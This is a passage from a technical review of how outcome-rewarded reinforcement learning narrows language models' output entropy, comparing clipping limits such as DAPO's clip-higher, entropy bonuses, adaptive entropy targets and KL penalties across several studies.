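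Adding new problems during long training runs may delay the narrowing. *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) describes a method that keeps adding newly written variants of the training problems. Entropy stayed fairly stable, and both pass@1 and pass@32 kept rising after ordinary training had levelled off. The paper attributes these gains to the stable entropy, but new problems also give the model more to learn from, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. Other work trains for many more steps while controlling entropy and KL divergence.

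Whether any of these solutions are new depends partly on k. Suppose training raises a problem's success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. At k = 128, the chance of solving it rises from 1% to 72%, which looks like a new ability. With 100,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly have solved it too. A softmax policy gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so pass@k cannot prove that a solution was absent before training. Yue and colleagues argue that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model, partly because the base model found the trained model's responses easy to predict. That test used 16 responses to each of two AIME problems, too few to support a general claim.

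The limit does not seem to come from the model's size, since the same network could produce a wider range of solutions after learning them from another model. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and it outperformed its base model at every k they tried.

### Overconfidence and flawed reasoning

In Jin and colleagues' runs, GRPO raised the probability of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them. An overconfident model like this seldom tries alternatives to a flawed method. Across four settings of the entropy term, runs with lower entropy produced more overconfident models. Because Jin and colleagues set the entropy term themselves, this is better evidence of a causal link between entropy and overconfidence than a correlation within one run would be.

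However, part of the result follows from how they measured confidence. They used the average log-probability per token of the model's own responses. The negative of this average estimates policy entropy, so the finding that responses became more probable is largely another description of entropy collapse.

The narrower gap is also partly arithmetic. Log-probabilities cannot rise above zero, so they crowd together as the model becomes more certain. Suppose correct responses average −0.30 per token and incorrect ones −0.45, and training shrinks both by a factor of 20. Entropy fell by roughly that factor under GRPO in Jin and colleagues' main experiment. The gap would drop from 0.15 to less than 0.01, even if every correct response still ranked above every incorrect one. Measuring how often a correct response is more probable than an incorrect one would show whether the model had become worse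 at telling them apart.

The calibration result also provides little evidence about flawed methods, because Jin and colleagues sorted responses by their final answers. A response that reached the right answer through bad reasoning was counted as correct.

Ding and colleagues tested more directly whether flaws persist. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the correct answer but contain an invalid step. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of flawed positives stayed at about 30%. They conclude that it is hard to move a model from unreliable reasoning to genuine problem-solving through training.

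A constant share means that flawed and sound solutions increased in proportion. If accuracy rises from 20% to 40% and 30% of successes are flawed, flawed successes go from 6% to 12% of all responses and sound ones from 14% to 28%. Outcome rewards should produce roughly this pattern because they reward both equally. But Ding and colleagues also found that flawed successes were much rarer on problems the model usually solved than on problems it seldom solved, so their share should have fallen as the model improved. The share stayed constant, which is some evidence that training preserved flaws.

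The 30% figure is weaker evidence that any particular flaw became fixed. It is an average over many problems, so it would stay the same if new errors replaced old ones. It also depends on another model's judgement of which steps are invalid. To show that an early flaw persists, researchers would have to identify a specific faulty method near the start of training and count how often the model uses it until the end.

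When Ding and colleagues treated flawed positives as failures, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first but ended higher. This suggests that flawed positives help early in training, when the model can rarely produce a fully sound solution. Their final method, FAPO, gives a sound solution a reward of 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. In a group with one sound, one flawed and six wrong responses, the mean reward is −0.625, so the flawed positive gets a positive advantage. With five sound, one flawed and two wrong, the mean is +0.375, so it gets a negative advantage. With FAPO, the share of flawed positives fell, and accuracy was above the baseline at nearly every checkpoint.

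The baseline already included clip-higher, which is meant to slow the loss of entropy. But clip-higher does not always keep entropy high. In *Beyond Pass@1*, entropy fell continuously in the GRPO runs that used it. The baseline's use of clip-higher therefore does not show that flaws persist even when entropy stays high.

Zhu and Kang studied a more extreme case, in which the reward itself was wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reproduce answers it had written that they had confirmed were incorrect. Its reward on this data rose by 149% and its entropy fell by 9%. They call this a confirmation bias loop, because training rewarded errors that the model was already inclined to make. With one attempt (k = 1), the trained model still did better than the untrained one, but with more attempts it did up to 6.1% worse.

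The experiment shows that rewarding existing errors during training can strengthen them. It does not show that low entropy was responsible, because the labels and the entropy changed together. Entropy also fell by only 9%, compared with 95% in Jin and colleagues' GRPO run on the same model.

A steady loss of entropy is compatible with better learning, and entropy can fall more smoothly when training takes flawed reasoning into account. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) adjusts advantages on the assumption that a certain share of rewards is misleading. Without the adjustment, entropy in a Qwen model swung sharply up and down. With an assumed error rate of 10% or 15%, entropy declined smoothly and performance was more stable in the long run.

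### Isolating the cause

These experiments show that training narrows a model's output, makes it more confident and leaves many flawed solutions in use. The claim that low entropy causes a flawed method to persist is an inference, because none of these studies changes entropy alone and then counts how often the model uses that method.

A simpler explanation is that an outcome reward treats a sound method and a shortcut equally when both solve the problem, whatever the entropy. Ding and colleagues reduced the share of flawed solutions by changing the reward, as this explanation predicts. Entropy should matter more on problems where the shortcut fails, because the model can learn the sound method there only if it samples it.

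The source of the entropy may matter too. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) compared a uniform entropy bonus with changes to the weight of positive and negative rewards. It concludes that adding entropy uniformly is not the same as adding the kind that helps reasoning. When Shen and colleagues gave a model openings from a weaker model's solutions, entropy was higher only early in training, yet pass@k improved more at larger k. Their method also gave the model more groups with mixed results to learn from, so the higher early entropy is only one possible reason for the gains.

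A controlled experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would first fine-tune a model to solve one type of problem using either a shortcut that is right 60% of the time or a sound method that is right 90% of the time. Each method would begin with a recognisable line, so that a program could count how often each was used without judging the reasoning. The model would start out using the shortcut in most attempts.

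From that starting point, they would train four versions. Entropy would fall freely in two, and an adaptive bonus would hold it near its initial value in the other two. Within each pair, one version would get full reward for successes that use the shortcut, and the other would be penalised for them. If low entropy keeps the shortcut in use, holding entropy up should reduce the shortcut's share even when it earns full reward. If the shortcut persists because its successes earn the same reward as other successes, the penalty should reduce its share at either level of entropy.

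An ordinary entropy bonus might keep only the wording varied, so the researchers would also need a version that applies the bonus only to the opening line, where the model chooses its method. In another version, entropy would fall freely, but one response in each group would have to begin with the sound method. If the model gradually stopped using the shortcut in that version, a shortage of alternatives to learn from had kept the shortcut in place. Low entropy can cause this shortage, but researchers can fix it without raising entropy. Each version would need several runs, because chance can decide which method the model settles on. Testing on problems where the shortcut always fails would show whether the model had abandoned it or had only learned where it works.

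## Clip-higher and the effect of clipping on entropy

The upper clipping limit for a token is a multiple of the token's own probability, so rare tokens have much less room to rise than common ones. *DAPO* illustrates this with two tokens with positive advantages. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.012. Upper clipping never affects a token with probability 0.9, because its limit would be 1.08 and no probability can exceed 1. Clip-higher loosens the limit by raising ε_high to 0.28, while ε_low stays at 0.2.

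| Probability when sampled | Upper limit with ε_high = 0.2 | Upper limit with ε_high = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.128 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.896 |
| 0.9 | none | none |

In *DAPO*'s runs, the tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, so upper clipping mostly affected unlikely tokens. *DAPO* left ε_low unchanged because a higher value would let training push the probability of such tokens to zero.

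The extra room is small in any one batch, but it compounds because each new batch resets the ratio to 1. A token whose probability rose to the limit in every batch would take 22 batches to climb from 0.01 to 0.5 with an ε_high of 0.2, and 16 with 0.28. Both are short compared with a run of several hundred batches, so the 0.2 limit cannot by itself keep a regularly rewarded token rare. It does slow the rise of rare tokens, but not of common ones. Clip-higher also does nothing for a strategy that the model never samples, since clipping applies only to sampled tokens.

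### The ablation on Qwen2.5-32B

*DAPO* added its techniques to GRPO one at a time, training the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, and measured avg@32 on AIME 2024 after each addition.

| Training method | AIME 2024, avg@32 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + clip-higher | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for very long responses | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
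| + discarding groups that are all correct or all wrong | 50% |

Clip-higher accounts for two of the 20 points, or about 0.6 more problems solved per attempt at all 30. Its share might have differed if the techniques had been added in another order. The table also gives only one score per stage. With 32 attempts at each problem, random sampling alone gives each score a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The effect on entropy was easier to see. *DAPO* reports higher entropy and more diverse samples with clip-higher.

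### How each limit changes entropy

*DAPO*'s argument concerns individual tokens. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) worked out how clipping affects overall entropy in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. They call upper clipping "clip-high" and lower clipping "clip-low", terms that are easy to confuse with *DAPO*'s "clip-higher". Clip-higher makes upper clipping less frequent, so it should raise entropy if upper clipping lowers it.

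When clipping stops a token from contributing to the gradient, the effect is the same as setting its advantage to zero. The advantage that the update actually uses is therefore

A_used = A + max(−A, 0) · 1[ρ < 1 − ε_low] − max(A, 0) · 1[ρ > 1 + ε_high]

where ρ is the importance ratio and each 1[...] equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The second term cancels a negative advantage at the lower limit, and the third cancels a positive advantage at the upper limit. Putting A_used into the covariance theorem for natural policy gradient splits the entropy change in a context into three parts:

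ΔH ≈ η · ( E[A·s] + E[max(−A, 0)·s·1_low] − E[max(A, 0)·s·1_high] )

Here s = −ln p − H is the amount by which a token's surprisal exceeds the average, so it is positive for rare tokens. The labels 1_low and 1_high mark the two clipping conditions, and the averages weight each token by its current probability. The first part is the effect of the rewards without clipping. If the clipped tokens are rare, the second part adds to entropy and the third subtracts from it. The full formula also has a factor for how often training reaches the context.

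Suppose the current probabilities are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, which give an entropy of 0.22 nats. The rarest token has an s of 4.38. With an advantage of +1, it would raise entropy by 0.01 × 4.38 = 0.044 per unit of learning rate, and upper clipping prevents that rise. With an advantage of −1, it would lower entropy by the same amount, and lower clipping prevents that fall.

Clipping the most likely token would have the opposite effects, because its s is −0.17. But a probability of 0.95 cannot rise by 20%, and it would have to fall below 0.76 to reach the lower limit. The signs in the decomposition therefore hold only when one token has most of the probability, so that clipping affects only the others.

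### How much probability the top token needs

Park and colleagues prove that the signs hold after one update on one sampled token, if that token is the dominant one and its probability is high enough. This threshold depends on the clipping limits, the learning rate and the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a small learning rate, their formula gives about 98.7%.

Language models often meet this condition. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, the top token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% of positions after 360 steps. Before any outcome-rewarded training, the share was 76% to 86% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, depending on the test, and 50% to 70% for Llama3-70B-Instruct.

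The proof therefore leaves out a large minority of positions, including the most uncertain ones, where a model is most likely to be choosing between approaches. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so clipping may well have the same effect at those positions. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. In a run with clip-higher, they estimated the entropy change from every clipped token, regardless of the shape of the distribution. Updates clipped at the upper limit would mostly have raised entropy, and those clipped at the lower limit would mostly have lowered it.

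As a control, Park and colleagues trained a Qwen model with random initial weights, which gives nearly equal probability to every token. Its entropy varied by only about 0.00005 nats over 30 passes through the data, even though they tightened the clipping limits to 0.02 so that clipping would occur. They take this as evidence that the effect depends on the skewed distributions of pretrained models. The control is weaker evidence than it seems, because a uniform distribution has the maximum possible entropy, and near that maximum a small update barely changes entropy, with or without clipping.

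### Training on random rewards

Ordinary rewards make it hard to separate the effects of clipping and learning on entropy. Park and colleagues removed the learning signal by deciding each reward with a simulated coin toss. The first part of the decomposition then averages to zero, so only clipping should push entropy in a consistent direction.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K problems in this way, with three random seeds per setting. With both limits at 0.2, entropy fell even though there was nothing to learn. Raising ε_high increased entropy, and so did lowering ε_low, as the decomposition predicts. Entropy also rose when they removed upper clipping but kept lower clipping. Adding a small KL penalty did not change the direction of these effects.

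These runs also show that upper clipping has the stronger effect when the two limits are equal. The arithmetic suggests two reasons. On a log scale, the upper limit is 0.18 away and the lower limit is 0.22 away, so a token whose probability changes in equal proportional steps reaches the upper limit first. The decomposition also weights tokens by their current probability, which is higher for tokens whose probability has just risen than for those whose probability has just fallen.

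Entropy also fell under random rewards in small Llama and OLMo models, and under other reward distributions, including a bell curve. Park and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which training on random rewards clearly improved the scores of Qwen models but did little for Llama or OLMo models. They suggest that such training mainly reduces entropy, which then changes how a model reasons. But since entropy fell in all three families, the drop cannot by itself explain why mainly the Qwen models improved. Those models must also have differed in some way that let them benefit from lower entropy.

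The random-reward runs imply that a model trained with equal clipping limits comes to rely more on the strategies it already uses most, even when the rewards contain no information about which strategies are good.

### A paired test with AdamW

The decomposition assumes a separate logit for every token and plain gradient steps. The covariance theorems make the same assumptions, so it is uncertain how well either applies to real training. To check the direction of the effects under realistic conditions, Park and colleagues ran a paired test on Qwen2.5-3B with ordinary correctness rewards and AdamW.

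They made one update, in which every ratio started at 1 and clipping had no effect. They then made four copies of the model, optimizer state and data order. The second update used no clipping in one copy, only lower clipping in another, only upper clipping in a third, and both in the fourth. They measured the entropy of all four copies on the same text. They repeated the test for 18 combinations of saved model and batch, covering about 397,000 tokens.

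| Entropy effect, in thousandths of a nat | Lower clipping | Upper clipping |
|---|---|---|
| With the other kind of clipping off | +0.54 | −1.57 |
| With the other kind of clipping on | +0.64 | −1.48 |

Both effects are in the predicted direction, and upper clipping again has the stronger effect, by a factor of two to three. After a single update, entropy was 0.00094 nats lower with both kinds of clipping than with none.

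Because the copies differed only in how they clipped, this is the most direct evidence that clipping itself changes entropy in a model with shared weights. The figures are averages over the 18 combinations, with no measure of variation. Measuring every copy on the same text also excludes any entropy change caused by the model writing different responses.

### Training with one limit removed

With correctness rewards, removing upper clipping again left Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with more entropy, and removing lower clipping left it with less. But entropy fell even without upper clipping, whereas it had risen in the same setup with random rewards. Learning from correct answers therefore lowers entropy by itself, as the covariance theorems predict, and upper clipping lowers it further.

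To measure accuracy, Park and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on *DAPO*'s set of about 17,000 problems, with three matched runs for each setting. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500, a set of 500 somewhat easier problems. The table gives the average accuracy on the four tests, using checkpoints from steps 190, 200 and 210, and the standard deviation across the three runs.

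| Clipping | pass@32 | mean@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 |
| No lower clipping | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 |
| No upper clipping | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 |

Removing upper clipping raised pass@32 by five points and left mean@32 (also called avg@32) almost unchanged. With three runs per setting, the gain falls just short of significance at the 5% level in a t-test that ignores the matching of runs. The loss from removing lower clipping could easily be due to chance.

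The gain came mostly from the harder tests. Pass@32 rose from 26.3% to 38.2% on AIME 2024 and from 22.8% to 29.1% on AIME 2025. On MATH500 it dropped from 88.3% to 85.7%, but the standard deviation there was 11.3 points, compared with 1.2 for ordinary clipping. With three runs, that means the best and worst were at least 19 points apart. Removing lower clipping had a similar effect on the spread. Clipping is meant to keep training stable, and these runs suggest that removing either limit makes the result less predictable. The runs also made 16 updates per batch, and the ratios can drift further than they could with fewer updates.

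This experiment removed upper clipping altogether, so it doesn't measure the effect of raising ε_high to 0.28. In a separate search, Park and colleagues tried 15 combinations of milder limits on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with ε_high between 0.2 and 0.3 and ε_low between 0.1 and 0.3. Entropy changed gradually across most of this range, and settings with higher entropy generally had higher pass@32 on GSM8K. Mean@32 showed no clear trend with entropy. But at an ε_low of 0.1, entropy exploded for every value of ε_high, while at 0.15 it did not. A developer who lowers ε_low to preserve entropy can therefore ruin the run by lowering it slightly too far.

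### Four settings on one model

Jin and colleagues compared clip-higher with three other changes to the limits, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four updates per batch. Clip-Lower reduces the lower limit, 1 − ε_low, to 0.72, which lets the probability of unwanted tokens fall further. Clip-Tighter raises that limit to 0.88, and Clip-Free has no limits. The model's entropy before training was 0.366 nats.

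| Setting | ε_low | ε_high | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics, avg@64 | Mathematics, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Clip-higher | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Lower | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Clip-Tighter | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| Clip-Free | none | none | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

All four changes moved entropy in the direction that Park and colleagues' decomposition predicts. Clip-Lower, which makes lower clipping rarer, reduced entropy the most and had the lowest pass@64. This fits *DAPO*'s reason for leaving ε_low unchanged.

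Although upper clipping lowers entropy, the Clip-Free run, which had no clipping at all, ended at 0.067 nats, an eighth of clip-higher's level. If the decomposition holds for these runs, the difference must come from lower clipping, which clip-higher keeps. Clip-higher therefore seems to work because lower clipping raises entropy, and loosening the upper limit stops upper clipping from outweighing that effect.

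Higher entropy had mixed effects on accuracy. Clip-higher scored 2.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO on pass@64 but one point lower on avg@64. The drop in avg@64 came almost entirely from AMC 2023, a 40-problem test, where accuracy fell from 75.4% to 67.6%. Outside mathematics, programming accuracy fell from 12.4% to 5.9%, while instruction following improved slightly.

Clip-Free matched ordinary GRPO on average accuracy, and Jin and colleagues conclude that training can be stable without clipping when there are few updates per batch. Park and colleagues' runs used 16 updates per batch and varied widely, which is consistent with that condition.

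### Limits that depend on probability

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, object that clip-higher allows the same proportional increase for every token. This helps rare tokens rise, but it also lets fairly common ones rise for longer. For example, a token with probability 0.7 can reach 0.896 instead of 0.84, which concentrates the distribution further.

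They first extended the gradient beyond the usual clipping limits for one group of tokens at a time, either those with probabilities below 0.3 or those with probabilities above 0.7. Entropy moved in the same directions as when Hao and colleagues intervened on rewarded and penalised tokens.

Their remedy makes the threshold shrink as the token's current probability p grows, ε = αp + β with α negative. Since p is the importance ratio times the old probability, the upper limit on the new probability works out as

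π_new ≤ π_old · (1 + β) / (1 − α · π_old)

With α = −0.2 and β = 0.3, chosen for illustration, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.013, slightly more than under clip-higher. A token at 0.7 can rise only to 0.80, less than under ordinary clipping, and even a token at 0.9 now has a limit, at 0.99.

Chen and colleagues used these flexible limits to vary entropy on a schedule. In one schedule, the upper limit starts out flexible and returns to its usual value by the middle of the run, then a flexible lower limit brings entropy down. In another, training switches between raising and lowering entropy whenever entropy crosses a threshold. The table shows accuracy averaged over six mathematics tests.

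| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 51.4% | 46.7% |
| Clip-Lower | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Clip-higher | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Raise entropy, then lower it | 56.1% | 47.4% |
| Alternate between the two | 55.1% | 48.4% |

Both schedules did better than clip-higher on the mathematics model. On the general model, one did slightly better and the other slightly worse, but the differences are too small to interpret without repeated runs. The results support the idea that the best limit depends on a token's probability, but much of the benefit on the mathematics model could also come from lowering entropy near the end of training, which clip-higher alone does not do.

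### Results across papers

Clip-higher improved AIME 2024 accuracy in every comparison with otherwise similar training. The gain was 2 points in *DAPO*'s ablation, 1.9 in Jin and colleagues' run, 6.1 and 0.6 for Chen and colleagues' two models, and 3.8 and 4.1 for the two that Xu and colleagues trained. Chance is unlikely to produce gains in all six comparisons, though it could explain any one of them.

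Averages over all the mathematics tests in each paper are less consistent. Jin and colleagues found a loss of one point, Chen and colleagues found gains of 2.2 and 1.1 points, and Xu and colleagues found a gain of 4.3 points for both models. Three of these results come from training the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same problems, so the differences must come from the training setup, the choice of tests or chance. The choice of checkpoint may also matter, because Xu and colleagues saved the model every 10 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average on the same tests. This tends to inflate scores, especially for methods whose accuracy fluctuates.

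The effect on pass@k also varies, so preserving the probability of rare tokens does not reliably increase the number of problems that a model can solve. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that clip-higher had a lower pass@32 than ordinary GRPO on AIME 2024 (57.7% against 59.8%) and was within a point of it on three other tests. But Jin and colleagues found a gain for the same model, and Park and colleagues found a larger gain when they removed upper clipping.

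### Instability and on-policy training

Clip-higher has no target for entropy, so its effect depends on the rest of the setup. Entropy rose above its starting level in Jin and colleagues' run, oscillated noticeably in Xu and colleagues', and fell continuously in the GRPO runs of *Beyond Pass@1*. Cui and colleagues found that runs with clip-higher became unstable late in training. An ε_high of 0.28 that works for one model may therefore be too weak or too strong for another, and a developer has to watch the entropy curve to tell.

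Despite these problems, clip-higher spread quickly, probably because it needs no extra computation and changes only one number. Park and colleagues list several projects from 2025 that adopted it, including *ProRL*, which combined it with a KL penalty for long training runs. By 2026 it was a common baseline for new methods of entropy control, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues.

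Clipping limits have no effect under strictly on-policy training, because every ratio is 1. Entropy still collapsed in Xu and colleagues' on-policy run, so a model can lose entropy without clipping.

Despite the collapse, Xu and colleagues' two models each averaged 50.1% accuracy with on-policy training, slightly above the 49.8% and 49.1% they averaged with clip-higher. However, a later table in their paper gives one of the models 45.5% with on-policy training, the same as with ordinary GRPO, so the comparison is uncertain. If the higher figures are right, some of clip-higher's advantage over ordinary GRPO comes from offsetting a bias that on-policy training avoids, and a developer who can generate a fresh batch for every update has less reason to use clip-higher.

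## Entropy bonuses, adaptive targets and KL penalties

Clipping limits change entropy only indirectly. Developers can also act on it directly by adding it to the training objective:

J = J_GRPO + α · H

Here J_GRPO is the usual objective, H is policy entropy, and the coefficient α sets the strength of the added term, which researchers call an entropy bonus. In the tabular model, the bonus changes a token's logit at each update by

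Δz = −η · α · p (ln p + H)

The entropy bonus lowers the logit of any token whose probability is above exp(−H) and raises the others. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the logits change by −0.31, +0.16 and +0.15 per unit of η · α. These changes don't depend on rewards, so if the 0.2 token begins a valid alternative method and the 0.1 token is a mistake, the bonus raises both logits by nearly the same amount.

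### Thousands of wrong tokens

Scattered errors raise an entropy bonus far more than a second reasoning strategy does. A modern vocabulary can have about 150,000 tokens, and at most positions only a few make sense. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 99% and spreads the other 1% evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Its entropy is 0.175 nats, which would look healthy on a plot, but a 400-token response has a 98% chance of containing at least one random token. A free choice between two strategies at the start of a long response adds almost nothing to the average entropy per token.

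The size of the vocabulary also makes the coefficient hard to set. Under plain policy gradient, rewards change a token's logit by η · p · A. The reward and bonus updates cancel when A = α (ln p + H), so training settles where each token's probability is proportional to exp(A/α). Suppose one token is right, 150,000 are wrong, and choosing a wrong one lowers the expected advantage by 0.01. The drop can be this small because one wrong token often doesn't change the final answer.

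| Coefficient α | Combined probability of the wrong tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.03% |
| 0.0006 | 0.9% |
| 0.0008 | 36% |
| 0.0010 | 87% |
| 0.0012 | 97% |

Doubling α from 0.0006 to 0.0012 takes the model from almost always choosing the right token to almost never choosing it. In real training, incorrect tokens are not all equally wrong and a run usually ends before it converges, so these figures don't indicate which coefficient to use. But they show why the range of usable coefficients can be narrow. That range also depends on the model and the problems, because both affect the gap in advantage.

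### Fixed coefficients

Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients for the entropy bonus. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A value of 0.005 held entropy steady, but the model did no better than with the other settings.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar sweep in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* and found a different range. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length and had been through one stage of reinforcement learning.

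| Coefficient α | Entropy in Cui and colleagues' runs | Entropy in He, Liu and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Little changed by the bonus | Fell towards zero |
| 0.0005 | Not tested | Exploded |
| 0.001 | Little changed by the bonus | Exploded |
| 0.005 | Steady | Exploded |
| 0.01 | Exploded | Exploded |

In an earlier experiment, He, Liu and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.005 prevented collapse better than 0.001 and gave higher test scores. They also tested 0.001 on two sets of mathematics problems, keeping every other setting the same, and entropy fell steadily on one set but rose steadily on the other. A coefficient that works in one run may therefore be ineffective or harmful in another.

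Training on very few problems creates a similar difficulty. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 32 problems from one field, mixed with 384 commonsense questions chosen for their difficulty and the uncertainty they produced. With a fixed coefficient of 0.001, entropy exploded late in training and the model wrote incoherent text. The table gives average test scores in three fields.

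| Training | Medicine | Physics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 problems only | 41.7% | 32.3% | 34.6% |
| With 384 selected general questions | 43.0% | 35.3% | 37.4% |
| With the questions and an entropy bonus | 42.8% | 34.4% | 38.3% |
| With the questions and HEAL's own reward | 44.7% | 37.2% | 41.3% |

Despite the explosion, scores with the bonus were within a point of those without it, so the bonus mainly added instability without an overall gain. The instability may arise because a model trained on so few problems soon solves some of them every time. The groups of responses to those problems then have zero advantages, but the bonus still acts on them. He, Liu and colleagues discard such groups partly for this reason.

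Liu and colleagues credit the entropy bonus to the Skywork report, but they tested it with a fixed coefficient, at a value that had already made entropy explode in the Skywork sweep. Their result is therefore not evidence against the adaptive method that the Skywork report recommends.

Liu and colleagues' own method, HEAL, rewards a pattern of uncertainty instead of its average level. It records the entropy at each token of a response and compares this sequence with the sequences from other responses. A response earns an extra point if its closest match answers a general question rather than a problem from its own field. This point is worth as much as a correct answer, so a wrong response with the right pattern can earn the same reward as a correct response without it. HEAL's better scores suggest this did little harm in these runs, but the researchers did not test models larger than 8 billion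 parameters.

### A target for entropy

He, Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed coefficient with one that responds to measured entropy. The developer chooses a target, which was 0.2 nats for their models, and a step size, which was 0.005. A running value c starts at zero, and at each training step the algorithm does the following:

1. It measures entropy on the responses the model has just generated.
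2. If entropy is at or below the target, it applies a bonus with coefficient c. Otherwise it applies no bonus.
3. For the next step, it raises c by 0.005 if entropy was below the target and lowers c by 0.005 if entropy was above it.

The table follows the rule through six steps with invented entropies.

| Step | Measured entropy (nats) | c | Coefficient applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
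| 2 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

After the first step, the example keeps c at zero, whereas the published formula would lower it to −0.005. A negative coefficient would reduce entropy just when the bonus was needed. The report requires a nonnegative coefficient, so a working version must stop c from falling below zero.

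At step 4 the coefficient reaches 0.010, the largest value in the sweep of fixed coefficients. Holding it at that value made entropy explode, but the adaptive algorithm turns the bonus off as soon as entropy rises above the target, so it can use a strong bonus briefly.

A fixed coefficient fails partly because the pressure on entropy changes during a run. The covariance between probability and advantage is large at first and then shrinks, so a bonus strong enough to resist the early fall in entropy can be too strong later. The adaptive rule keeps adjusting the coefficient until entropy responds, so this pressure doesn't have to be predicted. However, the rule sets only a lower limit, so it doesn't bring entropy down if something else drives it up.

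He, Liu and colleagues tested the rule in a setup with four updates per batch, where entropy collapsed quickly. The rule prevented the collapse and raised the average score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a programming test. But entropy remained unstable, and they advise against the rule when there are many updates per batch. They suspect that the bonus, which covers the whole vocabulary, raises the probability of many unwanted tokens. Delay may also contribute, since the algorithm measures entropy once and then makes four updates with the same coefficient.

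Their results also leave it unclear how often the rule is needed. With one update per batch and no bonus, entropy declined slowly and accuracy kept rising. After 2,700 steps, this run scored 69.2% on AIME 2024, 53.3% on AIME 2025 and 50.5% on the programming test. Their released 7-billion-parameter model, trained with the adaptive rule and a different schedule, scored 70.2%, 54.6% and 47.6% on the same tests. Unlike Xu and colleagues' on-policy runs, the Skywork ones avoided collapse, perhaps because they started from a different model, one trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

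*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* addresses the vocabulary problem by computing the bonus over a reduced set of tokens. A smaller set limits the push towards wrong tokens but may leave out useful ones. The paper compared adaptive and constant coefficients for this bonus. Test scores were similar, but the adaptive coefficient saved computation. With the constant coefficient, entropy rose sharply in the middle of training, and responses grew longer as the model repeated itself.

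Researchers still have to choose the target. Jin and colleagues, for example, used the model's entropy before training. Any target on average entropy can be met by random wrong tokens as well as by a second method, since both raise the average.

### Targets that change during training

A model may need more entropy early in a run than at the end. Chen and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the size of the reward gradient is at most 2H, where H is the entropy. If entropy falls from 0.4 to 0.02 nats, the largest possible gradient shrinks by a factor of 20, and the model can learn little more. By the end of a run, low entropy does less harm and makes the output more consistent.

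Chen and colleagues' alternating schedule raises and lowers entropy between two thresholds. The lower threshold stays at a fifth of the model's initial entropy, while the upper one falls linearly from the initial entropy to meet it. For a model that starts at 0.4 nats, the lower threshold is 0.08, and the upper one is 0.24 halfway through training. At that point, if entropy falls to 0.08, the algorithm raises it until it passes 0.24, then lowers it again. The swings become smaller as the thresholds converge. Another schedule lets entropy fall first, raises it before it collapses, and then lowers it again.

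Unlike the Skywork rule, these schedules can lower entropy as well as raise it. They also change the clipping limits instead of adding a bonus. Clipping affects only tokens that the model has sampled, so the schedules do not directly raise the probability of the thousands of tokens it has never sampled.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

A KL penalty towards a reference model can also preserve entropy, if the reference has plenty of it. Subtracting β · KL(π‖π_ref) from the objective is the same as adding

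β · H + β · Σ π ln π_ref

The first term is an ordinary entropy bonus. The second favours tokens that are likely under the reference model, which removes most of the vocabulary problem. Training now reaches equilibrium when each token's probability is proportional to π_ref · exp(A/β), so a token with very low probability under the reference model stays rare unless its advantage is much higher.

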